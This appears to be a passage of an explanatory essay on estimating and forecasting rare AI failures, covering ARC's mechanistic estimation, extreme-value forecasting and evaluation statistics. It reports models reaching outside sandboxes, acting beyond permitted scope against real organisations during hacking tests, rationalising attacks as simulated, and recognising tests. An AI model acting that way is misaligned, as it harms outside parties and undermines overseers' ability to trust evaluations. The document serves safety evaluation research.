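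The estimates also vary greatly between similar prompts. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings of that question, the estimate was 19%. Rewording typically changes the estimate less, but an evaluator still cannot infer a model's risk across many users from one prompt.

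### Uncertainty about a computation

Extrapolation uses some information from inside the model, but still starts from sampled runs. Someone who has the weights could in principle do without runs, since the weights and the input together determine the output. An engineer with the agent's weights and a task file is uncertain about the outcome only because she hasn't done the computation.

Philosophers call this logical uncertainty. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, describes a subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. Such a gambler would give a 50% probability that the trillionth digit of π is even, although mathematics determines the digit.

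The engineer can run the agent on one task file, but not on every possible input. Even 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262, the size Wu and Hilton's models use, allow about 10¹¹⁷ inputs, so she has to guess what running the agent on all of them would show.

The usual rules of probability don't allow such guesses. They give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a person who follows them perfectly must already know the result of every computation. If the engineer gives a deletion a probability of 0.0002 in a fully specified run, an opponent who has run the agent can offer her bets that are certain to lose her money. But the opponent had to do the computation first, which suggests a weaker requirement, that she avoid certain losses only against opponents whose computing power is also limited.

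Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed this idea in 2016 under the name logical induction. In their model, a market trades tickets that pay one pound if a mathematical statement is true. Each day, a program proves more statements, and the market sets prices for the rest. The traders are computer programs, and each must choose its trades within a time limit that grows only moderately from day to day. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

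Suppose a tenth of a long series of statements are true, and no trader can find a pattern that picks them out. The ticket prices must then approach 10 pence, because otherwise a trader could keep making a profit by buying or selling tickets. This resembles Dwork and colleagues' requirement that no auditor with limited computing power be able to distinguish forecasts from results. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices, but it is far too slow for practical use. The guarantees hold only in the long run, so the price on a given day could be badly wrong.

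### The presumption of independence

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a more practical rule in 2022. If we know of no connection between two quantities, we presume that they are independent and estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. We revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 13.8² ≈ 191 cases. The same argument gives 1 in 191 for n and n + 1, which is wrong because one of them must be even. Mathematicians can correct both estimates without counting any pairs, by accounting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on. The estimate becomes zero for n and n + 1 and about 1 in 145 for n and n + 2.

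The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, their probabilities can be multiplied to give a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ for the catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas estimating the catastrophe's probability directly takes roughly 10¹⁸.

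Wrongly assuming independence here could make the estimate a trillion times too low. If all three conditions have the same cause and always occur together, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Three conditions for a deliberate act of sabotage might well have such a common cause, namely the model's decision to carry it out.

### Matching the performance of sampling

An estimator that presumes independence unless there is a known connection draws unusual conclusions from test results. Suppose a function takes n bits as input and outputs 0 or 1, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is about 0. Someone then tries a hundred inputs, and all give 1. A sampler estimates the average as 1, assuming that the other inputs are like these. The Alignment Research Center wants its deductive estimator to give 100/2ⁿ. This counts the hundred checked inputs and keeps the original estimate for the rest,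 because there is no structural reason to change that estimate.

The center calls this a mechanistic estimate. The term has no formal definition, but the informal rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule allows choosing at random what to examine, but not generalising from those choices.

The center's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that such estimates can be as good as sampling. For any type of network there should be an estimator G that receives the weights, an explanation of their structure, and a tolerance ε. The explanation can be at most about as long as the weights. G must then

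- take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network,
- have a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples achieve on average, and
- be mechanistic.

In the version described so far, the explanation could simply contain the answer. The full version therefore gives the network an extra random input, the context, and requires G to use the same explanation to estimate the average output for different contexts. There are far too many contexts for the explanation to list all the answers.

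The argument for the principle is that large deviations from a sensible guess should have reasons. Suppose a sensible guess is that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The explanation might be that parts of the circuit share inputs. Or it might be that only ten of the bits matter, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

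Number theory provides an example where deduction would easily beat sampling. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repetitions, and −1 if it has an odd number. The Alignment Research Center considers the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰. Sampling 10,000 random numbers typically gives an error of about 0.01. A deductive estimator that checks 10,000 values assumes the rest sum to zero, so its estimate is within 0.00001 of zero. If the values of λ behave like coin tosses, the true average is about 0.00003 away from zero, and the deductive estimate is hundreds of times closer to it than the sampling estimate.

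The center overstates the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, when it says that the independence of the values would follow from it. The hypothesis implies that the sum grows hardly faster than it would for coin tosses, but the individual values are connected. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) is always −λ(i). An estimator given this advice could fill in extra values without computing them.

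Cryptography suggests a more serious difficulty. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does on each input. If a network's weights were like this, there might be a reason for its failures that nobody could extract. The center proposes to watch the training process and build up the explanation as the structure appears. It hopes this would take about as much computation as the training itself, roughly doubling the total.

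### Random networks and trained networks

The center has shown that mechanistic estimates can be more efficient than sampling for one kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between weighted sums and a fixed function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate one particular network's average output when its inputs are independent numbers from a standard bell curve.

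For a single neuron, we can calculate the probability of a rare output from the weights, without any runs. Suppose the neuron computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Its variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so its value also follows a standard bell curve and exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. Measuring this probability accurately by sampling would take many thousands of runs.

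In a deeper network the values stop following a bell curve, and neurons in the same layer are correlated because they have the same inputs. The algorithm therefore tracks means, variances, correlations and some higher-order cumulants, which measure how the joint distribution differs from a bell curve. It calculates these for each layer from those of the previous layer.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, sampling needs n times as many operations as the best version, where n is the network's width, if the width is large enough and the required error small enough. The proof covers polynomial functions between the layers, but the experiments also used other functions. For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four.

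Another test covered rare events, with the four-layer network outputting 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 random samples. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695. Sampling would need about six million runs for that accuracy. The algorithm remained the best of the methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

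Deeper networks are a problem, however, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often run slower than sampling because nobody has optimised them for real hardware.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to find better methods for deep random networks, including methods that use sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, and the blogger jamesrahenry reported that well-designed sampling was still the best approach. The second phase used networks with 16 layers and four times the width, and closed in October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

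Trained networks are even harder because training can make particular high-order connections between neurons important, and the algorithm cannot determine which ones to track. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* provides very small trained networks as test cases. One has just 10 weights and is trained to pick the smaller of two random numbers.

On a graph of the two numbers, the correct answer changes along the diagonal. The network's answer changes along a line tilted very slightly from the diagonal, because two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, so the error rate is the share of a full circle between the two lines. This is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate.

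Researchers at the center could roughly match sampling on a related network with 32 weights. They had not managed it for one with 432 weights, which they said would be a major breakthrough. *Returning to ARC (Christiano, 2026)* points out that nobody can derive from GPT-5.6's weights how often it solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, although anyone can measure that rate. Christiano gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

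Even a complete explanation of the weights would not provide the input distribution D. The Alignment Research Center accepts that nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. Its researchers are willing to learn this from samples because such frequencies did not arise in order to please or fool them, whereas training might have produced a model that pleases or fools them.

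### Frequency or credence?

These methods estimate a frequency, the share of inputs from D on which the model shows the behaviour. For the network with 10 weights, the derivation gives that frequency almost exactly. In harder cases, the estimate depends on presumptions that might be wrong, and is closer to a credence about the frequency. Someone who accepts the presumptions and knows only that the next input comes from D can also use the estimate as her credence that the model will show the behaviour on that input.

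A gambler should not always accept mechanistic estimates. In the example of the hundred inputs, suppose the function takes 20 bits. The mechanistic estimate is then 100/2²⁰, or about 0.01%. But if the inputs were a random sample, a hundred 1s in a row would have a probability of under 1% unless the true frequency was above 95%. A gambler who offered odds based on the mechanistic estimate would soon lose her money. By design, the estimate leaves out the evidence that the sample is representative, so it is not a reasonable credence for someone who has that evidence.

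A random sample from D is representative of D even if the model is deceptive, so deception alone is not a reason to ignore the sample. The sample is unhelpful when the behaviour is too rare to appear in it, or when deployment inputs are not drawn from D.

The two kinds of estimate also come with different guarantees. Someone who samples can calculate how often a random sample would give a wrong estimate for the particular model being tested. Wu and colleagues' guarantee for estimates from weights holds on average over networks with random weights, so it does not apply to a particular trained model.

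For the rarest failures, doubts about the explanation can matter more than the estimate. Suppose a mechanistic analysis gives a catastrophe a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ per input, on the assumption that it requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶. An engineer is 90% confident that the conditions are independent, but thinks there is a 10% chance that they always occur together, in which case the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶. Her credence in a catastrophe on the next input should be 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. That is a hundred billion times the mechanistic estimate, and nearly all of it comes from her doubt about independence.

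## Using the probabilities to evaluate and forecast deployed AI

AI companies publish rates of bad behaviour for their new models, but such a rate is not the probability that a model will misbehave in ordinary use. One published rate measures how often an agent uses material from outside its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

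### What the 3.1% counts

The 3.1%, about 56 scenarios, is a share of inputs, like the coding agent's 200 files in a million. Anthropic chose the scenarios, and the weights stayed the same across them.

More is public about Siren, a similar Anthropic test. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that each scenario gives the agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside it that would help finish the task. Faisal counts 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, the same ones for every model. Some scenarios add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure.

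The models in Siren ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, and these safeguards can differ between products with the same weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the widely available Claude Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2 but has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A rate for the model without safeguards may therefore differ from the rate for either product.

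The rate also depends on which behaviour one counts. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, lists three: trying to reach something outside the sandbox, using it, and using it without any reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios, but used outside material without authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%.

Faisal reports that removing instructions to search thoroughly, or text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by at most 6 points. When the instructions named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary, every model reached outside 68% to 96% less often.

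The fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Mythos 5 in scenarios like these. The test results don't give the probability of an escape at a particular company, and 杨 notes that Anthropic warns against reading Siren's results as real-world risks. To estimate that probability, the company would also need to know how often its agents meet a weak sandbox with something tempting outside. If this happens in one session in 1,000, and escapes never occur in other sessions, a 3.1% test rate implies an escape in about one session in 32,000.

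The choice of denominator can matter even more when the incidents are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic first found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found the same three cases and a fourth that it had identified in the meantime, a rate of about one in 120 million. An automatic filter had flagged 9.2 million of those transcripts for closer review, and the rate among them was one in 2.3 million.

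Anthropic also built a simulated copy of one of the incidents and ran newer models in it. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* puts the rate of severely harmful actions there at 31–33%, down from 82%. The 31–33% rates are relevant to deciding whether to repeat that kind of hacking test. They are very weak evidence about how the models would behave when helping a user with a spreadsheet, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

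The unit also matters, because a low rate per completion can mean a much higher rate per task. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, the document that describes the model's safety tests, reports some kinds of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one piece of output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds during a task. If each task has 100 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean misbehaviour in up to 1% of tasks.

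### Error bars and the questions they assume

The usual error bar on a rate r, measured on n scenarios, starts from the standard error:

standard error = √(r(1 − r)/n)

For a rate of 3.1% across 1,800 scenarios, the standard error is 0.41 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from 2.3% to 3.9%.

This interval estimates the model's rate in a much larger population of scenarios, such as all those the same people might have written by the same method. The formula treats the 1,800 scenarios as a random sample from that population. The interval doesn't describe variation between runs, because a greedy model run again on the same scenarios with the same arithmetic would give the same 56 cases. There is therefore no sampling error for a reader who cares only about these 1,800 scenarios. If she wants to know the rate on her own users' tasks, the interval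 may be far too narrow, because those tasks come from a different population.

When a model samples its tokens, each scenario has its own elicitation probability, and the error has two parts. With K runs of each scenario,

variance of the measured rate = B/n + W/(nK)

Here B is the variance of the elicitation probabilities between scenarios, and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. Under greedy decoding W is zero, so extra runs do not help. If instead every scenario had the same elicitation probability of 3.1%, B would be zero, and ten runs of each scenario would reduce the standard error from 0.41 to 0.13 percentage points. One run per scenario cannot distinguish these two situations, because both produce about 56 cases.

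Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a smaller test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations. The standard error is 6.2 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 9% to 33%. That interval applies to further runs of the same challenge under the same conditions. More runs would not show how often the model would do the same in a different challenge.

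Counting actions instead of runs would give a different number. According to Red Sky Alliance, AISI logged 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs across the models it tested, and warned that this was a count and not a rate. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, but only 8% of the runs contained any such action.

Scenarios that share a component also provide less information than their number suggests. Siren's 1,700 scenarios use 26 sandboxes, or about 65 scenarios each. If some sandboxes are much easier to leave than others, results within a sandbox will tend to agree. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by

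1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of scenarios in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 65 and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 7.4 times as large. For a reach-outside rate of 21%, the 95% interval would grow from about ±2 points to about ±5. (The value 0.1 is only an example.)

Comparisons between models are easier because both models get the same scenarios, so the evaluator can focus on those where they differ. Claude Opus 5.5 used outside material in 3.3% of the 1,800 scenarios, or about 59, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 56. If both models used it in the same 28 scenarios, then only Opus used it in 31 and only Mythos in 28, so they differ in 59 scenarios. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √59, or 8 scenarios, so a gap of 3 is not evidence of a real difference. The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is about 650 scenarios,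 far more than chance would produce.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

An error bar describes the average rate. Developers also want to know about the worst queries among the millions that a deployed model will receive, and most of those never appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast them from a few hundred or a few thousand test queries.

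The method starts by measuring each test query's elicitation probability. One way is to sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour. Calculating the model's probability of writing a specific harmful answer takes less compute, because it requires only a single pass through the model. Both approaches can reveal differences between queries that have never produced the behaviour. One may have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹ and another 10⁻⁴.

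The next step is to rank the queries by elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among n queries. A test set of 1,000 queries is enough to estimate Q(100) and Q(1,000), but not Q(100,000).

To extend the ranking, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

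The score rises with p, from minus infinity at p = 0 to plus infinity at p = 1. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory describes what the upper ends of distributions look like, and one common shape is known as the Gumbel. If the scores have it, then at the upper end

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which is −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this score back into a probability gives Q(n).

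In terms of p, the straight line means that the exponent shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the test gives Q(100) = 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast continues like this:

| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
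| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

The double logarithm in the score keeps the probability below 1. Adding 2 to the exponent at each step would instead give a probability of 1 at 100,000 queries and an impossible 100 at a million.

Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries, which is 1.7% for 100,000 queries in the example. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 1.7%, the behaviour frequency is one in 100,000. The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

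1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For 100,000 queries in the example, this comes to about 10%. It is far higher than the worst-query risk because the small risks from hundreds of queries add up.

For the main experiments, a version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared their forecasts with what happened in larger sets. Their baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten.

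| Average error, in powers of ten | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Behaviour frequency, 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. So most forecasts are fairly close but some are very far off, and a developer with one test set cannot tell which kind she has. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, and underestimating is the more dangerous error.

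The errors were much smaller when the researchers measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, which is closer to real use. The average error for worst-query risk was then 0.17 orders of magnitude. In three cases out of four, the forecasts were right about whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

Under greedy decoding, every elicitation probability is 0 or 1, so every score is infinite and no line can be fitted. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment that used questions with two answers, one of them bad, such as a way for the model to gain power. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and recorded the probability of the bad answer. A greedy model picks that answer when its probability exceeds 50%. A prompt that gives it 45% is therefore closer to a failure than one that gives it 1%,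 although the greedy model behaves well with both. The forecasts of how many prompts would cross 50% had an average error of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the baseline.

A token's probability can be used to forecast a deterministic system's behaviour only if that behaviour is a single choice. Whether a coding agent deletes a test may depend on dozens of commands, in which case no single token's probability measures how close the agent came to deleting it.

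The forecasts also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and the "deployment" queries came from the same generator as the test queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales because the line only has to extend a little further on a logarithmic graph. That is reasonable if the line stays straight, but ten points cannot show whether it does.

### A thousand copies of one model

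The aggregate risk is a product over separate queries, so for deployed copies of a deterministic model, it matters greatly whether the copies get separate queries.

Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.001 probability of failing on a randomly drawn input. If every copy gets its own independent input, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If all the copies get the same unknown input, they all do the same thing. The probability that any of them fails is then only 0.1%, but if one fails, all 1,000 do. Intermediate cases are also possible, for example if each input goes to a group of copies:

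| Different inputs | Probability of any failure | Copies that fail with each bad input |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The expected number of failures in every row is one. If each deleted test loses a company an hour's work, the rows are equally bad on average. But they differ if the damage grows faster than the number of failures. For example, a hospital network can cope with one faulty copy more easily than with 1,000 at once.

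Copies also make poor backups for each other. If harm occurs only when two systems both fail, and each fails independently with probability 0.001, the probability of harm is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. It is still one in 1,000 if the second system is a copy of the first with the same input. The same problem arises when a developer uses a model to monitor another copy of itself, though the monitor's input differs at least slightly because it includes the first copy's actions.

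Sampling helps only partly. If the shared input has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the copies use different seeds, they fail independently again, and the probability of at least one failure returns to 63%. But 0.001 can also be an average over inputs with very different probabilities. For example, 1% of inputs might have an elicitation probability of 10% and the rest zero. A shared input then causes no failures 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time about 100 of the 1,000 copies fail.

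An ordinary test with independent inputs measures the 0.001 but not how often deployed copies share an input, which depends on the users. Many customers may ask their agents to install the same software update on the same morning, or thousands of agents may read the same web page. Anthropic investigated four break-ins in 481 million transcripts, and they had a common source of this kind, since all four happened in hacking tests built by one outside partner.

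### When deployment differs from the test

If some deployment inputs are of a kind that never appeared in the test, the tested failure rate applies only to the others. Suppose 10% of a deployed agent's tasks are of a new kind, and the other 90% have the tested failure rate of 3.1%. The overall failure rate is then between 2.8%, if the agent never fails on the new tasks, and 12.8%, if it always does. We can calculate this range without assuming anything about the new tasks, but narrowing it requires some reason to think that they resemble the old ones.

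Jones and colleagues do not test changes in inputs in their experiments. They suggest that developers could build test sets from past use or a small trial release, and keep updating the forecasts after launch. New abilities make forecasting harder, because people give a stronger model tasks they would never have given the old one.

An attacker can do more damage than a change in ordinary traffic. An attacker who tries files at random on the greedy coding agent has a 63% probability of finding one of its 200 bad files within 5,000 tries and 95% within 15,000, and can then reuse that file. If the agent instead sampled its tokens and had a 0.02% elicitation probability on every file, searching would not help, because each attempt would succeed with probability 0.02% whichever file the attacker used.

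A defender needs to know how many attempts a particular kind of attacker would need, and whether anyone would notice them. The average rate does not show this, since it is the same for both agents. The highest elicitation probability is not enough either, because for a greedy agent it is 1 whenever a bad input exists, even if finding that input would take longer than the age of the universe.

Worst-query risk partly addresses this, because it forecasts the best of n attempts. But in the experiments of Jones and colleagues, the simulated attackers wrote all their queries in advance and never learned from the answers. Jones and colleagues also point out that a test that actively searches for bad inputs may find one so strange that nobody would ever send it, or may miss the ones that real attackers would find.

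A third threat is that the model recognises the test. A deterministic model behaves the same way in a test and in deployment if the complete input is identical, so it can only recognise a test through some difference in the input, such as an artificial company name or a suspiciously convenient password. Evaluators could avoid such differences by replaying real users' tasks as tests. However, a replay matches exactly only until the agent does something new. From then on, the evaluator has to simulate the rest of the world convincingly.

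Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a system's misbehaviour are weakening in AISI's pre-deployment tests.

A model that thinks it might be in a test does not necessarily act differently. Anthropic's researchers looked for changes in behaviour by reading the model's internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes their finding that a judging model linked signs of awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

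A simple calculation shows why this matters. If a model treats a share t of test scenarios as tests, the measured rate is

r = t × r_aware + (1 − t) × r_unaware

Suppose the measured rate r is 3.1% and the model never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested. If it thinks so in 43% of the scenarios (t = 43%), its rate in the remaining scenarios is 3.1%/0.57, or 5.4%. If t is 90%, that rate is 31%. The 43% comes from a different set of tests, so the 5.4% is only an illustration. The higher t is, the less a low measured rate shows about how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

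The effect can also go the other way, because a model may take more risks if it believes that nobody can get hurt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

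That seems right for Mythos 5, which had made the same mistake with real targets. More generally, an evaluator needs estimates of both r_aware and r_unaware. She could estimate them by changing only the clues that reveal that it is a test and comparing the results.

### Forecasting a single event

A developer might ask whether the next Mythos model will use outside material in more than 5% of the same 1,800 scenarios. Once the weights, decoding and arithmetic are fixed, so is the answer, even if nobody has run the test yet. A forecast of 20% is then a credence about an unknown fact. Before training finishes, the forecast also reflects uncertainty about which weights training will produce.

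The question is at least clear, because it specifies the scenarios, the threshold and the counting rule. If the question were "Will the next model be deceptive?", forecasters could argue afterwards about who was right.

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and result. It also works for a single forecast q, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better.

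| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | −0.02 | −3.91 |
| 0.02% | 0.00000004 | 0.9996 | −0.0002 | −8.52 |

Both scores reward honesty. If a forecaster's real credence is p and she announces q, the Brier score she should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

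This is lowest when q = p. The second term remains even then, and she can reduce it only by learning more about the model.

The Brier score is almost the same for forecasts of 2% and 0.02%, whether or not the event occurs. The logarithmic score is much worse for the 0.02% forecast if the event occurs. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a probability of 0.02% should arguably score much worse than someone who gave it 2%, so the logarithmic score suits forecasts of rare events better.

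A single result cannot show that a forecast of 20% was correct, but it is evidence about which of two forecasters to trust. If the new model exceeds the 5% threshold, the forecaster who said 20% gave that result ten times the probability given by the forecaster who said 2%. Anyone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour the first by ten to one. If the model stays below the threshold, that person should favour the second, but only by 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to one.

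Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 50 independent events and is perfectly calibrated, the number that happen will be between 2 and 9 about 94% of the time. But if such events happen only 5% of the time, the number will still fall in that range about 72% of the time. Checking smaller probabilities takes far more forecasts. By the formula for failure-free trials, it would take about 3,000 forecasts without an event to show with 95% confidence that the events' average probability is below 0.1%.

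Forecasts about AI are also seldom independent. Twenty questions about next year's models may all depend on whether one training method works, and a forecaster who misjudges that method will get them all wrong. Her record then provides much less evidence than twenty independent questions would, as with Siren's scenarios that share a sandbox.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell cases apart. Suppose 20 of 100 models show some behaviour. One forecaster says 20% for every model. Another says 80% for 20 of them, of which 16 show it, and 5% for the other 80, of which 4 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better average Brier score, 0.07 compared with 0.16. Only the second would help a developer decide which models to examine.

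A good forecasting record on one kind of question may also fail to carry over to another. Someone can be well calibrated about next month's benchmark scores but have no idea how likely a future model is to commit sabotage, and it is hard to build a record on catastrophes.

Some forecasts may never be reliably checked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says it is "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. (A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend.) The supporting claims, about earlier models, the training and Anthropic's own tests, use only the weaker terms "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons, but they give much less support if one cause, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, could undermine several of them.

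Nobody can score a forecast that misalignment is "very unlikely" unless it includes a number. Even with a number, observers would count the forecast as correct whether the misalignment was absent or hidden. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by asking about something observable, such as whether a named outside auditor will report a certain kind of sabotage within a year. The answer then also depends on how good the auditor is at finding that kind of sabotage.
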